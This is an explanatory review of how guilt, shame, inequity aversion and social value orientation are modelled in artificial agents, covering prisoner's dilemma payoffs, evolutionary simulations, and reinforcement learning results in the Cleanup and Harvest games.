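# Modelling guilt and shame in artificial agents to produce prosocial behaviour

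## Guilt, shame and the problem of cooperation

In computational models of guilt and shame, an agent incurs an internal penalty, or changes its behaviour, after harming or failing another agent. Computer scientists, biologists and philosophers build these models to find out whether this mechanism can make agents cooperate against their self-interest. They usually test it with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate or defect.

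The game has four payoffs: T (the temptation to exploit a cooperator), R (the reward for mutual cooperation), P (the punishment for mutual defection) and S (the sucker's payoff, for cooperating with a defector). *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* reports that the most common values in the literature are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Payoff to you | The other cooperates | The other defects |
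|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 (R) | 0 (S) |
| You defect | 5 (T) | 1 (P) |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 (T) and cooperating earns 3 (R). If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 (P) and cooperating earns 0 (S). A self-interested player will therefore defect whatever the other does. Two such players earn 1 each, although they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, defection "strictly dominates" cooperation, and mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing their choice alone. The same holds for any payoffs where T > R > P > S.

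In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if all act selfishly. Farmers who graze too many cows on a shared pasture are in one. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a survey, describes sequential social dilemmas, in which learning agents act in a simulated space over time and cooperation takes a series of actions rather than a single choice.

Repeating the game gives even a selfish player some reason to cooperate, because the partner can respond to a defection in later rounds. The best-known strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. But O'Connor (2019) points out in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* that a single mistaken defection can trap two cooperative reciprocators in a cycle of retaliation. With the payoffs above, two tit-for-tat players would then alternate between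 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 per round instead of the 3 they would get from steady cooperation.

Outside enforcement is another remedy, but punishing a defector always reduces the punisher's own payoff, as O'Connor notes, so everyone would rather someone else did it. Guilt attracts designers because it needs no enforcer. Suppose an agent's guilt subtracts γ (gamma) from its payoff each time it defects. If the other player cooperates, defecting is now worth 5 − γ and cooperating is worth 3. If the other player defects, defecting is worth 1 − γ and cooperating is worth 0. Once γ is above 2, cooperating is better in both cases, whether or not anybody is watching.

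There is some evidence that guilt works this way in people. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025) cites an experiment by Ketelaar and Au in which inducing guilt made previously uncooperative players of the repeated game more cooperative. It also cites the biologist Robert Trivers, who speculated that guilt evolved because it makes defection less attractive. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) suggests that designers of future artificial agents might include guilt to bring the agents' behaviour into line with human expectations.

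Fear keeps an animal out of danger, but guilt leads people to make amends that leave them worse off, accept punishment or even punish themselves, which is why O'Connor calls it a puzzling emotion. An agent whose guilt makes it cooperate unconditionally scores 0 against every defector it meets, while the defector scores 5. Most of the evolutionary models address whether guilt can bring an agent benefits that outweigh such losses.

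### Guilt and shame in psychology

Modellers take the terms "guilt" and "shame" from psychology. In an account that *When style meets strategy* describes as highly influential, guilt is a judgement on an act ("I did something bad") and shame is a judgement on the whole self ("I am a bad person"). Psychologists often add that shame involves being seen by others while guilt can stay private, and that guilt prompts people to repair the harm while shame prompts them to hide.

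Researchers disagree about how sharply shame and guilt can be distinguished. Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018), in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, find exceptions to each of the usual criteria. A person can be ashamed of something while certain that nobody will ever learn of it. A son who falls short of his parents' standards may dread their disapproval but feel no shame, because he does not share those standards.

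In their review, Miceli and Castelfranchi also question the idea that guilt leads to repair and shame to hiding. People fend off guilt by playing down the damage or disparaging the victim, and guilt that they do acknowledge may lead to self-punishment that helps no one. Shame sometimes comes with a wish to undo the wrong. In one set of studies they describe, ashamed people worked to restore their damaged self-image, and withdrew when restoring it looked too hard. So shame may prompt either hiding or repair, depending partly on whether repair seems feasible.

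Part of the evidence for the standard view also comes from a questionnaire, the Test of Self-Conscious Affect, that has the view built into its items. The shame items mostly describe condemning oneself and withdrawing, while the guilt items describe regretting an act and making amends, so it is not surprising that guilt looks like the constructive emotion. Miceli and Castelfranchi propose a different distinction, in which guilt is perceived responsibility for harm and shame is a perceived failure to match one's ideal self. *The Moralizing Effect* adds that lay people do not consistently distinguish between the two words, although work in psychology and neuroscience supports treating them as two emotions.

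Models need cruder definitions. Here, guilt is an internal penalty or change of behaviour that an agent's own harmful act triggers, and shame is an internal penalty that depends on how others judge the agent, or on whether they see or punish what it did. This distinction is close to the old contrast between private and public, which Miceli and Castelfranchi reject as a definition of the human emotions. It is practical because a program can record whether another agent observed an act, while nobody has an equally simple way to program an ideal self.

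Shen (2018), in *The evolution of shame and guilt*, instead built the contrast between guilt and shame into how agents behave. Shen's error-prone agents sometimes defect by accident. A guilt-driven agent then cooperates with its victim at their next meeting, and does not retaliate if the victim defects in return. A shame-driven agent either avoids the victim or, in a variant that Shen calls denying, defects on the victim again. The simulation assumes the disputed link between shame and hiding, so its results cannot be evidence for that link.

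### Trigger, size and effect

Anyone who programs guilt or shame into an agent has to decide what triggers it, how strong it is and what it does. Papers do not always describe these choices separately, and two models of "guilt" can differ on all three.

For guilt, four triggers recur:

- An agent may lose reward whenever it is ahead of the others, which is the "advantageous" half of inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs.
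- It may lose utility when it gives a partner less than it believes the partner expected, a motive that economists call guilt aversion.
- It may keep a count of its own offences and react when the count reaches a threshold.
- It may pay a cost for breaching a moral standard, whatever anyone else received or expected.

The same move can meet some of these criteria but not others. If an agent defects against another defector, both earn 1, so neither is ahead, and a partner who expected defection has no reason to be disappointed. But a counter of all defections still goes up by one, and an agent whose standard is "always cooperate" has broken it.

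If every defection triggers guilt that lowers an agent's payoff by an amount γ greater than 2, cooperation is always the better choice, as shown above. If only exploiting a cooperator triggers this guilt, the best move is to do whatever the partner does, because 3 is better than 5 − γ when the partner cooperates and 1 is better than 0 when the partner defects. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both stable, and which one a pair of agents reaches depends on where they start and what they expect of each other.

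The size of the guilt penalty is often the least principled part of a model. In a single round of the running example, a self-interested agent exploits cooperators if the penalty is 1.5 but not if it is 2.5, so a result can depend on a number the designer picked. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, observe that designers usually choose the scale of such terms by hand, and they try instead to estimate it from human data.

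The simplest way to model the effect of guilt is to lower the reward from which an agent learns. Guilt can also reduce the agent's actual payoff, or make it switch strategy, as in Shen's simulation. It can also serve as a signal to others. According to the studies that O'Connor reviews, people who express remorse tend to receive milder punishment, but if apologising requires no sacrifice, it encourages agents to fake remorse and defect again.

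A model may combine several of these effects. In the model of Cimpeanu and colleagues, each agent has a guilt level that starts at zero and rises by one with each act the agent counts as wrong. When the level reaches the agent's threshold, the agent can give up γ of its payoff to lower the level by one, and some types of agent also switch from defection to cooperation.

### Evolutionary simulation and reinforcement learning

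Most of the models run on one of two experimental methods, and guilt faces a different test in each.

An evolutionary simulation starts with a population of agents, each with a fixed strategy such as "always defect" or "defect once, then make amends". The agents play one another and collect payoffs, which the modeller treats as fitness. Every so often an agent compares its payoff with another's and may copy the other's strategy, so that strategies which earn more tend to spread. No agent has to reason about anything. Cimpeanu and colleagues use a standard copying rule, under which agent A adopts the strategy of agent B with probability

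1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

where f_A and f_B are the two payoffs and β sets how strongly the difference counts. With β at 1, an agent earning 3 copies one earning 5 about 88% of the time, and the reverse happens about 12% of the time. With β at 0, copying is a coin toss.

Cooperation also depends on who meets whom. In a "well-mixed" population, any agent may play any other. In a structured population, agents play only their neighbours on a grid or network, so cooperators can form clusters that protect them from defectors.

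Guilt initially puts an agent at a disadvantage in this setting. An agent that defects on a cooperator and then punishes itself by 2.5 keeps only 2.5 of its payoff, while a guiltless defector keeps the full 5. Guilt-prone strategies therefore spread only if the cooperation they later secure gains them more than they lose through self-punishment. Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?* notes a further limit of the 2025 study, which tested in simulations whether guilt could survive and spread once the researchers had introduced it, but did not model how it might first arise. In the same article, Sarita Rosenstock, a philosopher who has modelled guilt herself, warned against drawing strong conclusions from any single simulation, since each rests on many assumptions.

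In reinforcement learning, an individual agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after them, and gradually shifts towards whatever has brought more reward. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) stresses an advantage over game-theoretic models, which is that the agent needs no prior knowledge of how its environment works. The paper also explains that social dilemmas are hard for such learners because part of the harm from a defection comes later, through what other agents learn from it, and the defector may never learn from its own experience to connect that harm to its defection. Designers therefore often add a term of their own, called an intrinsic reward, to the reward from the environment.

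Guilt fits this scheme as a negative intrinsic reward. An agent that earns 5 by defecting against a cooperator and receives a guilt term of −2.5 learns from a total reward of 2.5. Cooperating would have earned it 3, so it gradually learns to cooperate. Its game score is still 5. Experimenters can and should measure game score and intrinsic reward separately, because a group whose agents gained only intrinsic reward would not have solved its dilemma. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), for example, reports that its agents got significantly less reward from the intrinsic term than from the game.

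A reinforcement learning agent cannot remove the guilt its designer gave it. It may earn less than a guiltless rival, but the rival's strategy does not replace its own. Success in reinforcement learning therefore shows that guilt can steer behaviour, but not whether guilt would survive competition. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) combines learning with evolutionary competition in one experiment. Its agents learn during their lifetimes from an intrinsic reward computed by a small neural network, whose weights evolve across generations. The paper also cites a prediction from evolutionary theory that evolving such weights one individual at a time does not lead to altruism when individuals meet at random.

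Both methods model behaviour, so "guilt" and "shame" refer to what a mechanism does. Science News describes the guilt of the 2025 agents as a self-imposed penalty that nudges them towards cooperation after a selfish act, and the models don't require the agents to feel anything. O'Connor adds that if altruistic behaviour prospers under certain conditions in an evolutionary model, so would any psychological trait that produces it, and the trait cannot be identified from the model. Only evidence from outside the simulation can show that the mechanism should be called guilt rather than sympathy or a dislike of unequal payoffs.

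## Guilt as dislike of being ahead: learning agents in shared-resource games

An agent that loses reward whenever it is ahead of others needs no concept of harm or blame, only a way to compare payoffs. The usual formula comes from economics. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, set out to explain why people share and cooperate in some laboratory games but act as if completely selfish in others. They proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes, and gave player i in a group of N players the utility

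U_i = x_i − (α_i / (N − 1)) Σ max(x_j − x_i, 0) − (β_i / (N − 1)) Σ max(x_i − x_j, 0)

where x_i is player i's own payoff and each sum runs over all the other players j. The first penalty grows with the lead that others have over i, and α (alpha) sets its weight. The second grows with i's lead over others, and β (beta) sets its weight. Later authors nicknamed α "envy" and β "guilt". The second nickname is loose, because β penalises a lead whatever caused it, including luck.

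Fehr and Schmidt assume that β lies between 0 and 1 and is no larger than α, since people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead. At β = 0.5, a player who is ahead of one other is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over. At β = 1, the player would be willing to throw the dollar away to narrow the gap, which they find implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 would be willing to give up a dollar to reduce the payoff of someone who is ahead by 1.25 dollars.

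In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula gives these utilities:

| Utility to you | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 − 5α |
| You defect | 5 − 5β | 1 |

Against a cooperator, defecting puts you ahead by 5 and is worth 5 − 5β, so cooperating is at least as good once β reaches 0.4. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, derives the general threshold, (T − R)/(T − S). Against a defector, no value of β makes cooperating the better choice, because neither choice puts you ahead. Envy makes cooperating with a defector even less attractive, since the cooperator ends up 5 behind.

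An agent with β above 0.4 is therefore a conditional cooperator. Its best move is to match its partner's, as with guilt that only exploitation triggers, so two such agents have a second equilibrium in which both cooperate. Fehr and Schmidt show that mutual defection remains the only equilibrium if only one player has a β this high. But if the players move in turn and the second can see the first's move, even a selfish first mover should cooperate with a guilt-prone second mover, who will cooperate in return.

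When players move simultaneously, an agent's best choice can depend on what it expects the other to do. Suppose β is 0.6, so that exploiting a cooperator is worth 2. An agent with no envy (α = 0) should cooperate if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. If α is also 0.6, the threshold rises to 80%, because being exploited lowers the agent's utility by a further 3.

Cooperation is even more fragile in larger groups. Fehr and Schmidt analyse a game in which each player can put money into a common pot that pays every player a fixed fraction of each dollar contributed. With four players and a fraction of one half, a single player with β below 0.5 makes zero contributions the only equilibrium, because the others would suffer too much from being behind the free-rider.

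Envy can support cooperation instead of undermining it when players can punish, meaning that they can pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing the contributions. One player with β of at least 0.5 and α = 4 can then sustain full contributions from all four, provided that taking a dollar from a free-rider costs less than about 27 cents. Zero contributions can also remain an equilibrium, but the evidence from people fits the general pattern. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt review, 73% of participants contributed nothing in the final round when they could not punish, while about 80% contributed everything in one experiment that allowed punishment.

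### From one round to a long game

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned this utility into an intrinsic reward for reinforcement learners. They used games in which selfish acts bring immediate rewards and the damage to the group builds up later.

The original formula compares final payoffs, but in a long game rewards arrive at different moments. Suppose one agent eats an apple on step 10 and another eats one on step 12. A comparison of each step's rewards would put the first agent ahead on step 10 and the second ahead on step 12, although they have done equally well. Hughes and colleagues instead compare a running sum of each agent's rewards, in which older rewards count for less:

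e_i(t) = γλ · e_i(t − 1) + r_i(t)

Here r_i(t) is the reward agent i receives from the game at step t. The discount factor γ (not the guilt penalty, as earlier) sets how much the agent values later rewards, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. If γλ is 0.9, the first agent's apple counts for 0.81 by step 12, when the second agent's apple counts for 1, so the gap is only 0.19.

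The learner then maximises its game reward minus the two penalties, with the running sums in place of the payoffs:

u_i(t) = r_i(t) − (α / (N − 1)) Σ max(e_j(t) − e_i(t), 0) − (β / (N − 1)) Σ max(e_i(t) − e_j(t), 0)

To make this possible, the experimenters let every agent observe every other agent's running sum at each step.

The 0.4 threshold also no longer applies after this change, because the agent is penalised on every step while it is ahead. With a β of 0.05 and, for illustration, a γλ of 0.95, an agent that eats one apple while the others' sums stay at zero loses 0.05 on that step, 0.0475 on the next, and so on. These losses add up to 1, the full value of the apple.

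### Cleanup and Harvest

Both games take place on a two-dimensional grid. Agents earn 1 for each apple they eat and see only a 15-by-15 window around themselves.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, and they grow more slowly the more waste there is in a river elsewhere on the map. On each step, new waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 until it covers 40% of the river, at which point apples stop growing. Every episode starts just past that point, so no agent can eat until one has cleaned the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent at the river cannot pick apples in the field. Cleanup is therefore a public goods dilemma, because agents who clean give up time they could spend picking apples to provide something everyone can use.

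Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which individuals deplete something everyone shares. An apple regrows with a probability of 0.05 per step if at least three other apples remain within two squares, 0.02 if two remain, 0.005 if one remains, and 0 if none do. Agents do best in the short run by eating as fast as they can, but a stripped patch stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps.

Agents in both games can also fire a fining beam. If it hits, the agent that fired it loses 1 point of reward and the target loses 50. A miss carries no penalty.

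To confirm that these games are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues made some agents defect in Cleanup by removing their ability to clean, and made some cooperate in Harvest by stopping them from picking apples in sparse areas. They then compared what an extra cooperator and an extra defector would earn for each possible number of other cooperators. In both games, the payoffs had the structure of a social dilemma.

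The main experiments used groups of five agents, each learning independently with a method called A3C, in which a neural network chooses actions and estimates future reward. Training makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the estimate, and less likely when it turns out worse. Each agent learned from 24 copies of itself playing separate games in parallel. Baseline agents, which learned the same way but without the social penalties, failed to reach a good collective outcome in either game.

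Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. They tested the two aversions separately and varied how many of the five agents had them.

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of being ahead ("guilt") | Large improvement when all five agents have it | Small improvement when all five agents have it |
| Dislike of being behind ("envy") | No improvement | Large improvement, even when only one of the five has it |

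In the successful Cleanup groups, two of the five agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, which kept the apples growing for everyone. In Harvest, a single envious agent could fine the others often enough to make them harvest sustainably.

### Two routes to cooperation

Guilt directly penalises the agent that is ahead. In Cleanup, an agent that has been eating while others go without can reduce its penalty fastest by cleaning the river, which creates apples for the others. Agents learn this quickly by trial and error. In Harvest, the signal is noisier because who is ahead depends on an arrangement of apples that changes from moment to moment. Agents there must also learn to hold back, which is harder than learning to do something.

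Envy works indirectly, by giving agents that are behind a reason to fine those that are ahead. In Harvest, agents get fined just when they are eating too much, so they learn restraint. But in Cleanup, the fines do not make cleaning itself more attractive.

Hughes and colleagues add a simple model of why guilt deters defection only when enough others cooperate. Suppose that in the short term a defector earns d and a cooperator earns c, with d larger than c. If a share s of a large population cooperates, the average payoff is d − s(d − c), so each defector is ahead of the average by s(d − c). If guilt subtracts w times that lead from the defector's payoff, defecting is worse than cooperating only when w × s is greater than 1. With a weight of 2, more than half the population must already be cooperating. When nobody cooperates, nobody is ahead and there is no guilt, just as β has no effect against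 a defector in the prisoner's dilemma.

They argue that Cleanup meets this condition because the behaviour agents learn first produces several cooperators. In Harvest, agents learn to defect first, so there are few occasions for guilt but many defectors for an envious agent to target.

Hughes and colleagues describe the cooperation that envy produces as grossly inefficient. Each successful fine removes 51 points from the group, as much as 51 apples add. Apple consumption in Harvest rose much more than the group's net reward did.

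Some smaller games show the difference between the motives more clearly. Two agents sat in separate rooms and could affect each other only by pressing a button. Guilt-prone agents pressed a button that gave their own uneaten apples to the other agent, although this could only reduce their own reward. Envious agents also reduced inequality, but they did so by pressing a button that destroyed a richer agent's apples, which benefited neither agent.

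In Harvest, if one agent never learns to eat, the others put less pressure on the apples and the group's total goes up. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports leaving out such runs and cites Hughes and colleagues as doing the same. This removes a misleading kind of success, but it means the published curves cover only the runs in which every agent learned to eat.

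### Does guilt help agents learn about late consequences?

Hughes and colleagues also claim that the penalties make temporal credit assignment, the problem of connecting an act with its later results, easier. In Cleanup, an agent that never cleans may not run short of apples until many steps later, but it receives a guilt penalty while it is still profiting from its selfishness.

They tested the claim by delaying the same penalties. In Cleanup, delaying the guilt signal removed its benefit. In Harvest, agents likewise learned to police effectively only when the envy signal coincided with the overconsumption.

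This is fairly good evidence that timing matters. If the penalty worked only by making selfishness less profitable overall, a late penalty should have worked too, since it lowers the total reward by a similar amount. But a late penalty may arrive while the agent is cleaning, so part of the lost benefit could come from punishing the wrong act. Under either explanation, the agent doesn't have to learn that idleness causes shortages. The penalty gives it a more immediate reason to act differently, which helps the group only when being ahead now goes together with harming the group later.

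In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) retested the Hughes agent in a five-agent version of Cleanup, using a different learning algorithm, PPO. They point out that the running sum counts only past rewards, so an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that has just cleaned, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. When they set a strong penalty on being ahead, the agents stopped eating altogether, so they ended up with a weak one after tuning.

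A newer version adds an estimate of future reward to the running sum. It produced more apples than the Hughes agent and more than doubled the return of the poorest agent, and the five agents shared the cleaning about equally. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the estimate, because the new agents also had to infer one another's rewards instead of observing them. But when each agent could see only a 15-by-15 window, the estimate made agents perceive gaps that did not exist, and cooperation collapsed. Removing the estimate restored some of the cooperation.

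### Retests with other learners

Later researchers have often used inequity aversion as a baseline for methods of their own, and it has usually done worse than the 2018 results would suggest. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, compared it with an agent that values both a high reward for the other agent and an equal division. For two agents, the utility is

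u = (w · R_self^ρ + (1 − w) · R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where R_self and R_other are the two agents' returns (their discounted rewards from that step onwards), w is the weight on the agent's own return, and ρ (rho) controls the concern for equality. At ρ = 1 the utility is an ordinary weighted average. Lower values favour equal divisions. With w and ρ both at 0.5, returns of 5 and 5 give a utility of 5, while returns of 9 and 1 give only 4.

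Wei and colleagues ran Cleanup and Harvest with two agents. They made Cleanup harder by having the cleaning beam fail half the time, and counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode.

| Learner | Cleanup: group reward per step | Cleanup: runs in which both agents clean | Harvest: group reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0 of 10 | 0.49 |
| Rewarded with the group's average | 0.18 | 0 of 10 | 0.58 |
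| Inequity-averse | 0.14 | 2 of 10 | 0.43 |
| Altruistic and fair | 0.31 | 9 of 10 | 0.72 |

Inequity-averse pairs did barely better than selfish pairs in Cleanup and worse in Harvest. The Cleanup result also casts doubt on the direct route, because the inequity-averse pairs used the cleaning beam about as often as the selfish pairs (0.17 against 0.18 times per step). According to Wei and colleagues, these pairs reduced inequality mainly because the free-rider left some apples for the other agent. Leaving apples satisfies the free-rider's aversion to being ahead but doesn't produce more of them.

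In Harvest, the selfish pair's rewards were almost equal, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 1 means perfectly equal. Both agents overharvested, but neither was far ahead, so a penalty on unequal rewards gave them no reason to stop.

Wei and colleagues then varied the two parts of their own utility. Stronger altruism led to more cleaning in Cleanup and prevented the collapse of the apple supply in Harvest. A stronger preference for fairness divided the cleaning more evenly but had little effect on the total. In Harvest, fairness helped only at an extreme setting, and then only partly. Concern for how much others get therefore seems to account for most of the increase in the group's output, which may be relevant to the comparison with social value orientation.

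None of this refutes the 2018 results. Wei and colleagues used two agents, while Hughes and colleagues used five, and Wei's Harvest comparison used only one random seed. Wei and colleagues describe their baseline as comparing rewards at the previous time step, which may be a noisier signal than the running sum. They also report tuning their own utility but don't mention tuning the baseline's α and β.

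Other retests had similar results, though. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports that inequity-averse agents failed to learn effectively in four-agent Cleanup. The paper attributes this to their heavy reliance on individual rewards, arguing that agents in this game need to learn from the collective reward.

The results conflict most sharply over envy in Harvest, the condition in which Hughes and colleagues found their large improvement. In the seven-agent version that Mohamed and colleagues ran, inequity-averse agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's average return was −1,935. If the agents collected no apples, it would take about 38 successful fines to lose that much. An agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to fire at anyone who is ahead, including an agent that is harvesting sustainably.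 Hughes and colleagues needed only one envious agent as an enforcer, whereas here all seven had the aversion, which may explain much of the difference.

### Exploitation and unequal agents

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are easy to exploit, since groups solved Cleanup only when a large share of their members were guilty agents. An agent with guilt but no envy receives no penalty when a selfish agent eats the apples that its cleaning produced, so it has no reason to fine the free-rider. Like other reinforcement learning experiments, these did not test whether guilty agents would survive competition with selfish ones.

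Inequity aversion can also work through partner choice rather than a penalty on reward, and an evolutionary simulation suggests that this can limit exploitation. In *Inequity Aversion and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Ahmed and Karlapalem, 2014), agent i accepts agent j as a partner with probability e^(−λ|r_i − r_j|), where r is the payoff each has accumulated in the current generation and λ now measures i's intolerance of inequality. A defector that exploits a cooperator pulls ahead of it, so the two become unlikely to play again. Exploited cooperators are left with similar payoffs, so they tend to play with each other.

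Cooperators made up at least three quarters of the population for long stretches, even though they started at 10%. But once almost everyone cooperated, the more tolerant agents did slightly better because they turned down fewer games. Tolerance spread until defectors could invade. Cooperation then collapsed, and recovered only once mutation had produced enough intolerant cooperators. Cooperation was steadier when agents played only their neighbours on a grid. In both settings, it disappeared once cooperators gave up at least half as much payoff as the other player gained.

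Hughes and colleagues warn that designers must choose the mix of inequity-averse and selfish agents with particular care when agents are unequal to begin with. If one agent earns more from each apple than another, equal effort leaves it ahead, and it incurs guilt even though it hasn't taken more than its share. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) tested inequity aversion in a version of Harvest with unequal apple rewards. Agents modified to pursue fairness instead of equality earned higher returns and harvested more sustainably.

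## Social value orientation compared with guilt

An agent can cooperate without guilt if it values what others receive, whether or not it is ahead of them. Psychologists call the way a person weighs their own payoff against other people's social value orientation (SVO). Collins (2025), in *Human Influences on Decision Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, treats SVO as a stable, measurable trait. Guilt is a response to an event, such as harming a partner or getting ahead of one.

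The standard model represents SVO as an angle, θ (theta):

U = cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × other's payoff

An agent with a social value orientation of 0° cares only about its own payoff, at 45° it cares about both equally, and at 90° it cares only about the other's. Negative angles describe competitive agents, which lose utility when the other gains. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to interdependence theory in social psychology, which holds that people first convert a game's payoffs into what those payoffs are worth to them, and then play the converted game.

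Converting the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 gives this table:

| Utility to you | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 cos θ + 3 sin θ | 5 sin θ |
| You defect | 5 cos θ | cos θ + sin θ |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating lowers your payoff by 2 (from 5 to 3) and raises theirs by 3, so it is worth doing when tan θ is above 2/3, or θ is above about 33.7°. If the other player defects, cooperating lowers your payoff by only 1 and raises theirs by 4, so it is worth doing when tan θ is above 1/4, or θ is above about 14°.

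An agent below 14° therefore always defects, and an agent above 33.7° always cooperates, even with a partner that defects in every round. An agent with guilt (a β above 0.4) also cooperates with cooperators, but its best response to a defector is to defect.

An agent with an orientation between 14° and 33.7° cooperates with defectors and exploits cooperators, because it cooperates only when doing so takes little from its own payoff. If two agents were both at 25°, mutual cooperation would be unstable, and the only stable outcomes would be the two in which one exploits the other.

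These ranges depend on the payoffs. If the payoffs were 4 for mutual cooperation and 3 for mutual defection, cooperating with a defector would lower the agent's payoff by 3 and raise the other player's by only 2, so the threshold for cooperating with a defector would rise to about 56°. A 45° agent would then cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, just as a guilt-prone agent does. SVO therefore does not always produce unconditional cooperation. It makes an agent weigh its own loss from helping against the other player's gain, and a partner's defection matters only insofar as it changes those amounts.

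### Where the two formulas coincide

Hashidate rewrites inequity aversion in a form that makes the connection with SVO easy to see. When an agent is ahead of one other agent, its utility is

U = (1 − β) × own payoff + β × other's payoff

This is the SVO formula on a different scale. The two rank outcomes identically when the ratio of the weights is the same, which means that

tan θ = β / (1 − β)

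When β is 0.4, β/(1 − β) is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, which is the tangent of 33.7°, so both models have the same threshold for cooperating with a cooperator. A β of 0.5 corresponds to 45°.

When the agent is behind, its utility becomes (1 + α) × own payoff − α × other's payoff, so tan θ = −α/(1 + α). The angle is 0° with no envy, about −27° when α is 1, and approaches −45° as α grows. An inequity-averse agent therefore behaves as if its orientation changed with its position, from generous when ahead to selfish or competitive when behind.

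In this formula, "guilt" is the generous part of SVO, applied only when the agent is ahead. Guilt therefore cannot start cooperation in a group where everyone defects, but an SVO agent with a large enough angle can cooperate first.

### A target angle for learning agents

McKee and colleagues built SVO into reinforcement learners, but with a different formula. Their agents first calculate a reward angle, which describes how rewards are currently divided:

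observed angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

Each agent also has a target angle, which McKee and colleagues call its SVO. The agent loses reward in proportion to the gap between the two:

U = own reward − w × |target angle − observed angle|

where w sets the strength of the penalty. As in the inequity-averse learners of Hughes and colleagues, the rewards in the angle are smoothed over time.

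An agent with a 45° target aims for an equal division and loses utility by missing the target in either direction. In the running example, an agent that exploits a cooperator observes an angle of 0° (the other has nothing), and an agent exploited by a defector observes 90° (the other has everything). Both miss the target by 45°, and we suppose w is set so that this lowers utility by 2.5. The table compares this agent with two others, with the psychological formula rescaled so that its weights add up to 1.

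| Outcome (your payoff, the other's) | SVO of 45°, psychological formula | Guilt without envy (β = 0.5, α = 0) | Target angle of 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| You exploit the other (5, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The other exploits you (0, 5) | 2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Both defect (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three agents differ only when a partner exploits them. The partner's payoff of 5 then raises the agent's utility under the psychological formula, has no effect under guilt without envy, and lowers it under the target angle. The last column is identical to inequity aversion with α and β both set to 0.5. In this game, an agent with a 45° target is therefore a conditional cooperator, while an agent with a psychological SVO of 45° cooperates with everyone.

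McKee and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance, comparing their groups of 45° agents to earlier work on inequity aversion. By contrast, an agent with a 90° target meets that target perfectly when it is exploited, so with the same w it prefers to cooperate whatever its partner does. Only the higher targets in this model produce something like altruism.

The observed angle also depends on the ratio between rewards, not on their size. An agent with 2 apples whose neighbour has 1 has the same angle as an agent with 200 whose neighbour has 100. Inequity aversion would penalise the larger lead a hundred times as much.

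### Uniform and mixed groups

McKee and colleagues tested whether groups do better when their members have different orientations. They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play either Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with apples in separate patches. A patch regrows as long as at least one apple remains in it, but never regrows once an agent eats the last one.

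For each game, they trained 12 uniform populations, four at each target of 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, drawing each agent's target from a normal distribution with a mean between 15° and 75° and a standard deviation between about 6° and 11°. Equality in the table runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all get the same.

| Population | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
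|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents with a 45° target did little better than selfish ones, and in Cleanup they produced almost nothing. This fits the calculation above, since a group in which nobody has any apples is already equal. But McKee and colleagues chose w by testing it on groups of 90° agents, so the penalty may have been poorly suited to the 45° agents.

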